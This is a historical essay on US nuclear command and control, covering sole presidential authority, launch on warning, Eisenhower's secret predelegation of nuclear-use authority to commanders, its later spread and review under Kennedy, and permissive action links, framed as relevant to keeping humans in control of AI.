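# Nuclear predelegation and launch on warning, and what they suggest about human control of AI

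## How a nuclear launch decision is made, and two ways it can be loosened

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and machines a government uses to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, to get its forces to carry out that decision, and to keep them from using the weapons without one. In the United States, the central rule is that only the president or a lawful successor may order nuclear use. The rule dates to the 1940s, and officials still state it in much the same words.

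Two practices have loosened this rule for much of its history. Predelegation means authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, as President Dwight Eisenhower secretly did for senior commanders in the 1950s. Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before its first warhead lands, and US war plans have allowed for it since the 1970s. Neither practice repeals the rule, but predelegation lets subordinates make the decision, and launch on warning gives the president only a few minutes to make it.

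This history now bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because several governments have pledged that humans, not AI, will decide on nuclear use. In the American version, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) promises to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The pledge that a human will decide resembles the older promise that the president will decide, and there are decades of practice under that older promise to examine.

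### From sensor to launch

The equipment behind the rule is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and replacing these systems between 2025 and 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

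*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, is the most detailed recent public account of the launch process. Knight-Boyle interviewed General Robert Kehler, who once headed Strategic Command (the command in charge of US nuclear forces), and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff.

Planners designed the decision chain for a missile attack on the United States. It starts when infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a large rocket's plume, almost at once after launch. Ground stations send the data to Strategic Command in Omaha, to the National Military Command Center (the Pentagon's war room), and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs. Some minutes later, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts detect the missiles in mid-flight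 and estimate where they will land.

Officers then have to judge what the data mean. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a handbook chapter, divides the work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors detect an event, staff combine the readings with intelligence, they check by voice with the sensor sites that the readings are valid, and the NORAD commander makes an informed judgment of how likely it is that an attack on North America is under way. To support that judgment, the system compares two sources that rely on different physics. An infrared satellite detects a hot engine and a radar detects an object in flight, so a fault that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. This comparison helps a great deal but takes time, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a launch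 before the radars have added anything. Weaver told her that absolute certainty hardly exists in early warning. Strategic Command has written procedures for avoiding and managing errors. Hayes (2026) summarized them after their release in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, and would like nuclear-armed states to share such procedures with one another.

Duty officers normally bring in more and more senior people, ending with the president, but in a massive surprise attack the war room would probably bring him in immediately. He would join an emergency conference with whichever advisers the staff could reach, and the head of Strategic Command would probably brief him on his choices. Once the discussion turns to strike options, the senior officer on duty in the war room convenes a formal decision conference.

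The options are in a "black book" inside the Football, a briefcase of about 40 pounds that a military aide carries near the president at all times. President Jimmy Carter complained that the original contents were too dense for a fast decision, and the military cut them down to a short list that a former aide likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can pick from the list, ask Strategic Command to build a new option, or do nothing until any incoming weapons land. Building a new option during a crisis is feasible for a handful of weapons but not for hundreds.

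If he chooses a strike, he must prove his identity by reading a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The card only identifies him and does not unlock the weapons, though people often call its codes "the nuclear codes". The war room then turns his order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. The disarmament group Global Zero (2020) published a timeline in which the message goes out about twenty minutes after the enemy's launch.

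The crews are the last people in the chain. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, each controlled from underground by five two-officer crews. Bruce Blair, who served on such a crew in Montana, describes in *Loose Cannons* (2020) a midnight when the Pentagon ordered him and his partner to get ready to fire. They opened the safe, took out the launch keys and authentication codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs. Had a launch order followed, each crew would have checked its codes, entered the plan number and turned its keys at the appointed moment. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote. Two of the five votes are enough to launch all 50 missiles, and nobody can recall them after launch.

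### What sole authority means

No step in this sequence requires anyone to agree with the president. The formal policy dates from 1948, when the National Security Council resolved that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war. The Department of Defense confirmed in November 2024 that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". His authority rests partly on the Constitution, which makes him commander in chief, and partly on statute. The Brookings *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a federal law under which he can direct civilian agencies to hand nuclear weapons to the military for whatever use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". President John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the arrangement and that "history had given him this power".

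Neither the generals nor Congress can overrule a launch order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must, however, refuse an illegal order, and a nuclear strike has to meet the laws of armed conflict, which require military necessity, proportion between the harm and the aim, and a distinction between soldiers and civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Missile crews could hardly refuse on legal grounds, since they sit underground and don't know why the order was given.

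How much protection this gives depends on whether the president or the military starts the process, a distinction that Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described to the Senate in 2017. If the president demands a strike unprompted, the officers who receive the order can ask why, summon his advisers and slow things down, and Kehler is confident that they would. If the military alerts the president to incoming missiles, the same officers have no time for this, and some analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide. All the informal checks on a president take time, and the system exists mainly to respond to an attack that leaves almost none.

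Critics have proposed legal limits instead, such as a 2025 bill to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* cites polling that found 61 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a launch, but it describes legislation as unlikely to advance. Reformers mostly accept that a president under nuclear attack could not stop to consult Congress.

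### Always and never

Every nuclear command system has to ensure that the weapons work whenever the proper authority orders their use, and that nobody can use them without that order. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) calls the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma. Either demand is easy to meet alone. Keeping dismantled bombs in a vault would come close to preventing all unauthorized use, and giving unlocked bombs to every officer who might need one would come close to ensuring that an order could always be carried out. The Department of Defense requires its command system to ensure authorized use "under all threats and scenarios" and also to prevent accidental or unauthorized use.

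A safeguard that helps meet one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed or launched without a code, will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one if the people who hold the code are dead. Some safeguards serve both demands. Under the voting rule for missile crews, one crew acting alone cannot launch the squadron, but the missiles could still launch if six of the ten officers refused a valid order.

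Strategic Command measures "always" with tests set out in a June 2020 instruction, which the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines. The tests estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. "Never" is much harder to measure. Planners can count the crews that respond correctly in exercises, but nobody can count the unauthorized launches that a lock prevented. This may give planners a constant reason to worry about "always", because they can see when they fall short of it.

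Two fears about nuclear war also made planners favor "always". One was decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, concluded that a president caught in Washington could either command his forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but not both. The military responded partly with aircraft. The Air Force keeps a flying command center ready to take off within minutes, and the crew of a Navy aircraft can relay orders to submarines or launch land-based missiles from the air. These aircraft preserve the means of sending an order, but someone with the authority to give it must still be alive.

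The other fear was that an accurate attack could destroy most land-based missiles on the ground, because they sit in fixed silos at locations an enemy knows. Launching them in time would spare them, and the enemy's warheads would strike "empty holes in the ground", in the words of the National Security Archive, a Washington group that obtains and publishes declassified records. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and his co-author Tom Collina argue that the prospect of losing the missiles pushes any president toward launching. Submarines reduce that pressure because an enemy cannot easily find them and they could retaliate later. For that reason the Department of Defense could write in 2024 that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not depend on it, and that planners should go on reducing the pressure to do so. Under the same document, the silo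 missiles stay on day-to-day alert. That is in some tension with the rest of the policy, since those missiles gain the most from a quick launch.

### Five ways to meet the same attack

Predelegation means the president authorizes someone else beforehand to order a launch, in case he is killed before he can decide. Launch on warning means he orders the launch before the incoming warheads arrive, so that the missiles aren't destroyed in their silos. It also helps against decapitation, because the order goes out while the command system is still intact. Predelegation protects the missiles in their silos only if the subordinate also acts fast.

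The opposite of launch on warning is ride-out, which means absorbing a nuclear attack before deciding how to retaliate. Launch under attack has several meanings. The US Joint Chiefs define it as the same thing as launch on warning, while some officers used it for a slightly later launch, once the attack was confirmed. Russian military experts commonly take it to mean a launch after nuclear explosions on their own soil, which Americans would call a form of ride-out. Preemption means striking first because the enemy seems about to strike. The Department of Defense used to define a preemptive attack as one launched on "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack was imminent, but dropped the entry from its dictionary in 2011. According to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US nuclear war plan from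 1960, consistently included a preemptive option.

These arrangements, and any others a state might devise, can be compared by asking who decides, whether they decide in advance or during the attack, on what evidence, and in how much time. In an invented example, an enemy fires 200 missiles at American silos at 3:00 in the morning, and they will all land at 3:30. In the predelegation row only, nobody can reach the president or a successor.

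| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what evidence | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-out | The president | After 3:30 | Explosions and damage reports | Hours or days |
| Launch on warning | The president | 3:12 | Satellites and the first radar tracks | A few minutes |
| Launch under attack, in the narrower sense | The president | 3:20 | Satellites and radars that agree, with an officer's confirmed assessment | Some minutes more |
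| Preemption | The president | 2:00, before any launch | Intelligence that the enemy is preparing to fire | Perhaps hours |
| Predelegation | The president in general terms, a commander in the event | A signature last year, which the commander acts on at 3:45 | Explosions, and unanswered calls to the president | Whatever the instructions allow |

Ride-out is the natural baseline because it comes closest to what the public rule suggests, that the president chooses after learning what has happened. Predelegation changes who decides and when. A commander orders the launch under a judgment the president made earlier, in calm conditions, about a war he could only imagine. The commander may have excellent evidence, such as a crater. Launch on warning changes the evidence and the time available. The president still decides during the event, but he has only the evidence on a screen and minutes to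 weigh it. An official can therefore truthfully say that only the president may order a launch on warning, but would have to qualify the same claim about predelegation.

The Football is now a symbol of presidential control over nuclear weapons, but it once also held advance authorizations for using them without a new order from the president. On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed the president-elect its contents. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) recounts that these included a document for authorizing nuclear use in an emergency and a book of the existing advance authorizations, so that the United States "could not be caught by surprise".

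These arrangements can be combined. If a commander with advance authority over silo missiles received a radar warning while the telephone line was dead, all four answers would change at once. Presidents may also keep their intentions vague so that an enemy cannot tell which arrangement in the table it would face. The National Security Archive (2019) found this reasoning in a directive from President Ronald Reagan, which treated launch on warning partly as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

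## Eisenhower's advance authorizations, 1945 to 1960

### Truman's rule and the custody of the bombs

President Harry Truman neither wrote nor signed the order that led to the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, drafted it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. It directed General Carl Spaatz to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August 1945, and then to drop more as the project staff finished them. Knight-Boyle thinks Truman's exclusion from so much of this planning was probably a major reason he claimed authority over nuclear use that August.

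In 1948 the National Security Council resolved that the president would decide on any use of atomic weapons. The council did not seek a decision that year on whether, when or in what circumstances the United States would use them in a future war, according to a council staff paper in *1952 FRUS Staff Study*, part of the historian Alex Wellerstein's online archive The President and the Bomb.

Truman backed the rule by keeping the bombs with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so that the armed services had to ask for them. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the heads of the Army and Air Force urged Truman to give the military custody of them. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that Truman refused with a "poker face", telling them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to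 wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, adds that Truman later relaxed his position on custody but not his thinking about use.

Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history that the Pentagon commissioned and long kept secret, found that the government defended civilian custody rigidly at first and then relaxed it "with surprising speed" in response to military need and a growing Soviet threat. By December 1958 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were jointly proposing that military commanders hold dispersed weapons as the commission's agents. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the record of the meeting on that plan, Eisenhower said he sensed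 an "increasing lack of control" over the weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that dispersal lessened control but replied that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach a commander in time, and Eisenhower approved the plan.

The transfer gave commanders the bombs, so their instructions for what to do if they lost contact with Washington mattered far more.

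### Air defense comes first

Advance authority was easiest to justify for air defense, where there was the least time to decide. In 1954 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel on the danger of surprise attack. The panel reported in February 1955 that nuclear warheads should become the main armament against Soviet bombers, because a large blast makes up for poor aim. It also asked that the military receive "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", since a president could hardly give permission in the minutes after radar picked up a raid. The panelists thought the danger to people below was small, because they estimated that firing every air-defense weapon would release about as much energy as a single strategic bomb.

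Eisenhower signed the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" in April 1956. It covered air attacks on the United States and its territories, and extended to the coastal zones where the military identified approaching aircraft. Detailed instructions followed in December, and the Air Force declared its first nuclear air-to-air rocket, the Genie, operational on 1 January 1957. Air-defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961, according to research by the historian Christopher Bright in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

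The government meant to keep the authorization secret, but it soon appeared in print. In September 1957 *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, who headed the Continental Air Defense Command, whether he needed the president's permission to fire an atomic rocket. Partridge said yes, but that the president had already given it for any hostile aircraft in the system. He expected that his people would be on the phone "when the thing went off". Few readers seem to have noticed until a *New York Times* reporter wrote about the interview in October 1958 and caused a stir. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles asked for an explanation and learned that the Pentagon had cleared the interview. He then had the Pentagon issue tighter rules against public comment. Newspaper readers could therefore know that officers had advance permission to shoot down bombers with nuclear weapons.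 The much broader authority that Eisenhower was working on at the same time did not appear in print until the 1980s.

### From one sentence to a signed authorization

That broader authority began with a line in NSC 5602/1, a revised statement of basic national security policy that Eisenhower approved in March 1956, a month before he signed the air-defense authorization. Paragraph 11 committed the United States to integrating nuclear weapons with its other weapons and to using them, as the president authorized, in general war and in smaller operations. Eisenhower had added the line at the end of that paragraph after a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs on presidential authorization. The President and the Bomb prints it in full: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." The line reserves the choice to the president and establishes that he may make it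 before a war. That month he asked the State and Defense Departments to draft a policy on advance authorization.

A draft of February 1957 already contained most of the final structure. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) points out that an officer could act either if he could not obtain a decision from the president or if, in his own judgment, time and circumstances did not permit one. The second condition is much looser, because a commander could meet it even when he was able to telephone the president. The draft also excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor American forces, limited any use to the necessary military targets and the necessary size and number of weapons, and required the commander to report to the president immediately.

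Secretary of State John Foster Dulles discussed the matter in April with Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and Admiral Arthur Radford, Twining's predecessor at the Joint Chiefs, and Eisenhower approved the authorization on 22 May 1957. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, outlined its contents in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a September 1958 analysis for Eisenhower's national security adviser, Gordon Gray. The authorization kept the air-defense provision and added three more, which let commanders use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States from the sea, in defense of American forces abroad and in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authority could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, such as the Seventh Fleet.

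None of the new authority could take effect until the Defense Department wrote "implementing instructions", the State Department agreed to them and Eisenhower approved them. This took until 1959.

### Two years of drafting

On 27 June 1958 Eisenhower met senior officials from both departments to settle issues the departments could not resolve themselves. Dulles thought the president's sole control of the weapons was a great political advantage at the time, but according to Lay he did not press this point. He pressed a different objection, arguing that the instructions were bound to leak and that allied governments might impose restrictions or try to expel American forces if they learned that an American general could start a nuclear war from their soil. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven senior commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had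 shown them to nobody else.

Eisenhower also had doubts. He said at the meeting that authorizing a "local commander" "would be getting pretty far out", though he allowed that the need for speed might require more delegation. Burr (2001), who edited the instructions when they first became public, takes the remark as a reaction to loose wording in the draft. At the same meeting, Eisenhower heard about a plan to test-fire nuclear air-defense weapons over the Gulf of Mexico and agreed to reconsider it if Cuba or Mexico objected. A month later he approved moving or cancelling the test. In a real air raid, Partridge could have fired those weapons over American territory without asking the president.

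The meeting produced a compromise that addressed allies' concerns without changing the delegation itself. Commanders could not use nuclear weapons to defend forces abroad if doing so would violate an agreement with the host country. The State Department was to review those agreements and try to change any that got in the way. Lay compared the new draft with the old and noticed that one clause had become less restrictive. The original had required the consent of the country concerned, but the new wording required only compliance with any existing agreements.

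Lay found other weak spots in the draft. It defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its major forces, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to slip into a large American port. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also saw that permission to strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory, could become permission to retaliate when long-range weapons were involved.

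Eisenhower raised questions about the text that September, at Newport, and Gray brought a narrower version to the White House on 19 December. The president asked whether it applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray said that it covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower then asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he must destroy targets on land to save the rest of his force. He recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to build up into a major attack. If China attacked, he could imagine hitting the bases that threatened American forces, but not hitting Chungking "with big weapons". Quarles reassured him that the letter set out only principles and that each commander's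 instructions would deal with such cases. They also discussed what officers should do when they couldn't reach the president.

Eisenhower did not sign that day and kept the letter to study. The National Security Archive dates his approval of the instructions, subject to revision, to early 1959, while its *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives late 1959. Both dates may be right, because the general instructions carry dates from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960, and the Joint Chiefs worked them into separate orders for individual commanders around December 1959.

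A letter of 2 November 1959 to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles as deputy secretary of defense, came between the two. Eisenhower worried that the wording might amount to "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He wanted to approve the language of any further guidance himself, and he asked Gates to meet the commanders in person to make sure they were of "one mind" on the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

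Over these years Eisenhower extended the authority from bombers over the United States to submarines, overseas armies and full retaliation. He then spent two years narrowing the definitions, limiting who could read them and insisting on seeing the text again. The trouble he took suggests this effort was sincere, but none of his edits withdrew a category of authority he had already granted.

### What a commander could do

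The instructions went to the "unified and specified commanders", a small group of four-star officers who headed the regional commands and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. The table draws on the declassified instructions, the explanations Eisenhower heard in December 1958, and the National Security Archive's analysis of the 1957 authorization.

| Emergency | Who could act | Whether he had to consult the president | What he could strike |
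|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber attack on the United States | Air-defense commanders | No | The attacking aircraft, over the country or its coastal approaches |
| Attack on the United States from the sea | Commanders with forces in range | Not if time was too short | Attacking vessels in or near US waters |
| Major attack on US forces abroad | The commander of the region | Yes, if he could do so without losing his command | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
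| Nuclear attack on the United States | The head of the Strategic Air Command, and regional commanders | Yes, unless communication had become impossible | The country identified as the attacker |

Eisenhower regarded the cases in the first two rows as much less serious than the others because the explosions would take place in the upper air or at sea. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) describes later instructions that were still basically the same, and calls these two cases "essentially defensive".

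The conditions for retaliation were stricter. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly censored copy of the order to the Strategic Air Command, assumes that in a nuclear attack the president would know about as much as the Pentagon did. He would therefore give the order to retaliate unless immediate communication between him and the responsible defense officials had become impossible. The commander had to confirm through set procedures that a nuclear attack had occurred and make sure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He held it only until he could again reach the president or a lawful successor.

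The version for the Atlantic commander shows how hard it was to write such a rule. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and then try them all. If they all failed, he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred. Silence after an exhaustive search is decent evidence of a catastrophe in Washington, but faulty equipment or atmospheric interference can also cause it. The drafters evidently saw some of this danger, since the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

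The orders differed by command. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* gives the European commander authority to defend American forces abroad and to retaliate for an attack on the United States, but omits the provision for defending American coasts.

### A conventional attack on West Germany

The third row of the table departs furthest from the public rule. The instructions listed several kinds of major attack, including air strikes on a major American force and a "major assault" where major American forces were stationed. Apart from mentioning missiles, they did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional weapons. Burr's example is a sudden Warsaw Pact advance into West Germany that overwhelms the American troops there by conventional means.

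Suppose tank divisions attack the American-held front in West Germany at dawn in the spring of 1960, and no nuclear weapon has gone off anywhere. The head of European Command first has to judge whether this counts as an attack under the instructions. A border clash would not, but an assault by tank divisions on American divisions plainly would. He then has to make every effort to consult the president that is consistent with preserving his command. Washington is intact and the president is presumably alive, so the call may well go through, in which case the president decides. If lines are down or the front is collapsing faster than officials in Washington can gather, the commander may decide that he has no time to wait and use his own authority. He must check what the United States has agreed with the West German government. He may then use nuclear weapons against the advancing forces and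 pursue them into East Germany or Poland, with no more force than he needs to remove the local threat. He may not strike the Soviet Union, and his authority ends once he can speak to the president.

In this case the United States would have used nuclear weapons first, on a general's order, while the president was alive. The ban on striking Soviet territory was the main protection against a wider war, and it would have worked only if Moscow had shown similar restraint. Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war at the time, though the National Security Archive cautions that their statements may have been meant to influence foreign opinion.

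American war plans were also hard to reconcile with the ban. In a 1960 defense of the aircraft carrier that Burr published, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, described a plan by the American staff at NATO's military headquarters that gave first priority to the "immediate, automatic" attack of eleven control centers, seven of them in the Soviet Union. These strikes belonged to the plan for general war, not to a commander's emergency authority. But a general who had just used nuclear weapons against Soviet divisions would have had good reason to expect general war within hours, and to want those control centers destroyed before it began.

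### Why Eisenhower accepted the risk

Eisenhower was concerned partly with time and survival. Wainstein and colleagues found that by 1953 it was increasingly doubtful whether the national leadership would survive a surprise attack, and in the following years the Strategic Air Command put more and more of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Advance instructions were a simple way to make sure that someone could still send the bombers if the leaders were killed.

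In Burr's reading, Eisenhower also believed that Soviet leaders would not knowingly destroy themselves, so he did not expect a war in which anybody would use the authority and could tolerate the risks. He trusted his senior commanders not to exceed their instructions. And since the most plausible cause of a Soviet-American war was a fight over a place like Berlin, rules that kept a commander's response local might have seemed safer than no rules.

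In "Ike's Hair Trigger", a 1998 article that Burr considers the basic study of these decisions, the political scientist Peter Roman asked why "civilian leaders willingly reduced their control" in such a critical area and accepted greater dangers. Burr had more documents than Roman did and still found the question challenging.

The drafting record gives part of an answer. The civilians approved the authority in stages, starting with the most defensible one, and by 1958 they were arguing over definitions and host-nation agreements. Dulles raised the argument for leaving control with the president but let it drop. Secrecy also limited the number of possible critics, since officials made only three copies of the general instructions. But the usual explanation for predelegation, fear that the president would be dead, explains only the provision on retaliation. It hardly applies to the provision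 on a conventional attack in Germany, which makes more sense as a consequence of paragraph 11. If nuclear weapons were to be integrated with other weapons, and NATO planned to use them early in any major battle in Central Europe, then a general who had to telephone before using them could not carry out his war plan. Eisenhower's worries about torpedoes and the *Panay* suggest that he saw where this led, and he accepted it in limited form.

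### Who else believed they had the authority

Eisenhower's safeguards depended on the authority staying with a few senior officers whom Gates had briefed in person. Daniel Ellsberg, the defense analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said the authority had spread further in the Pacific. He had worked as a researcher for Admiral Harry Felt, who headed Pacific Command from Hawaii. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (The Press, 1977) reports a 1977 news conference at which Ellsberg said officers as junior as major had been authorized to order a nuclear attack. His example was a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg said the major "felt he could order these planes into action".

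*U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), a web article, includes Ellsberg's account of how the authority had spread. He said that Felt had delegated it to the Seventh Fleet, whose commanders had delegated it to their own subordinates, so that each level could act if it lost contact with the one above. Radio contact in the Pacific failed for part of every day. If Ellsberg was right, lost contact, a condition that Eisenhower had written for a nuclear catastrophe, was routine in the western Pacific. A major there would still have needed some reason to think that a war had started, but he could not have checked with his superiors while contact was down.

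Parts of Ellsberg's account have held up. He was right that Eisenhower had delegated authority to senior commanders in the field, and he said so twenty years before the first Eisenhower documents came out. The first step he described, from Felt to the Seventh Fleet, also fits the 1957 authorization, which allowed authority to be extended as far down as a numbered fleet. In the Nautilus Institute's *Standing Operating Procedure No. 1 for Atomic Operations*, a procedure from November 1956, the Far East Command likewise expected its commander to receive authority to use atomic weapons once large-scale hostilities began.

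The evidence for the lower steps is mostly Ellsberg's account. Delegation to a major would have violated the limit in the 1957 text, and by December 1958 Eisenhower was insisting on giving his specific approval before the authority was passed down even to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe. The orders that the National Security Archive published in 1998 were for the Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic and European commands, with none for the Pacific. The Archive's list of documents does not include the authorization to the Pacific commander that Ellsberg said he had seen in Eisenhower's handwriting. An order from Felt to his subordinates would settle the matter, but the list does not include one either.

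His testimony is better evidence of what officers believed than of what Felt had authorized, because it came from visiting the bases and asking them. The major told him what he thought he was allowed to do, and may have been wrong. But the major had the twelve aircraft, and nobody could have corrected him during a radio outage.

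## Predelegation after Eisenhower, 1961 to the present

### Kennedy keeps the instructions

According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), Goodpaster's note of the handover meeting on 19 January 1961, Eisenhower phoned for evacuation helicopters as a trial run and they arrived in exactly five minutes. Goodpaster then showed Kennedy the advance authorizations for retaliation, which covered the case where a president did not escape in time.

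McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, questioned those authorizations on 30 January, ten days into the new administration. The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination*, a document list for its Foreign Relations series, gives the subject of his memorandum as "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review". The National Security Archive quotes his warning about "decisions-in-advance". He wrote that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you".

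Bundy was describing the provision on attacks against American forces abroad. He presumably doubted that its ban on striking Soviet territory would keep the fighting limited. Ellsberg may have been one of his sources. In an interview reposted by Naked Capitalism (2017), Ellsberg said he briefed Bundy on the war plans and the delegation of authority to theater commanders during Bundy's first month in office, but that briefing could have come after the memorandum.

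Kennedy let the instructions stand. No released document explains why, but circumstances suggest a few reasons. The instructions were the arrangement for responding to an attack that killed the president, and Soviet intercontinental missiles had just cut the warning time for such an attack. NATO's plans still relied on early nuclear use, and revoking the European commander's authority would have meant changing those plans during the Berlin crisis of summer 1961. Keeping the instructions required no action, and few people knew enough to object.

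Kennedy worked on his own ability to give an order. In January 1962 his naval aide, Captain Tazewell Shepard, prepared questions for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They asked whether the president could order a strike without consulting the Chiefs or the defense secretary, what he would say when he called the war room, and how he would prove who he was. The National Security Archive concludes that Kennedy did not want to be limited to saying yes or no when the Chiefs asked him to authorize a strike. Bundy later told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that Shepard would run "random" drills, because "occasional practice has become a necessity". If the president could reach the war room quickly, commanders would have to act alone in fewer situations.

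The instructions therefore remained in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, during which the Air Force blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile. That experience may have turned McNamara against the instructions. On 26 January 1963 he told officials from the State and Defense Departments that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide whether to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. He was objecting to the provision on retaliation, which Bundy's warning had not addressed. Between them, Kennedy's two senior advisers on the subject had now criticized both provisions that could lead to nuclear war, but the president changed neither.

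When Kennedy was shot in Dallas on 22 November 1963, Ira Gearhart, the warrant officer carrying the Football, was at the back of the motorcade, and for a time the Pentagon did not know where Gearhart was. The Football is the briefcase through which a president would order a nuclear strike. Eisenhower had assigned his vice president, Richard Nixon, an aide with a second satchel, but Kennedy had made no such arrangement for Lyndon Johnson. Johnson learned about the Football only after he became president, from General Chester Clifton, a White House military aide. At the time, a few senior officers held written instructions for using nuclear weapons without a president's order.

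### Locks on the weapons

Kennedy changed the weapons more than the predelegation instructions. He ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for many of the weapons. The first locks were mechanical, and some had a combination divided so that neither of two people knew all of it. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories then developed an electromechanical switch that took a four-digit code from a portable device. Later models took six digits and then twelve, and locked out anyone who entered too many wrong codes. Soldiers could guard a locked weapon and load it onto an aircraft but could not detonate it, because the code would come only with the order to use it.

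The idea came up early in the administration, in connection with a task force led by General Partridge, who had told a magazine in 1957 about his authority to fire atomic rockets. A National Security Archive briefing book reposted by OpEdNews says the task force wanted steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, and that "permissive links" would strengthen controls against unauthorized use. Units in Europe already had orders not to fire, or make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the head of European Command.

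In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order adopted an option from a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that also covered weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. According to the OpEdNews repost, the locks were meant to stop an "individual psychotic" and to prevent premature use during high tension or combat. The second purpose was much more ambitious because it concerned sane officers under fire, the same people Eisenhower's instructions were for.

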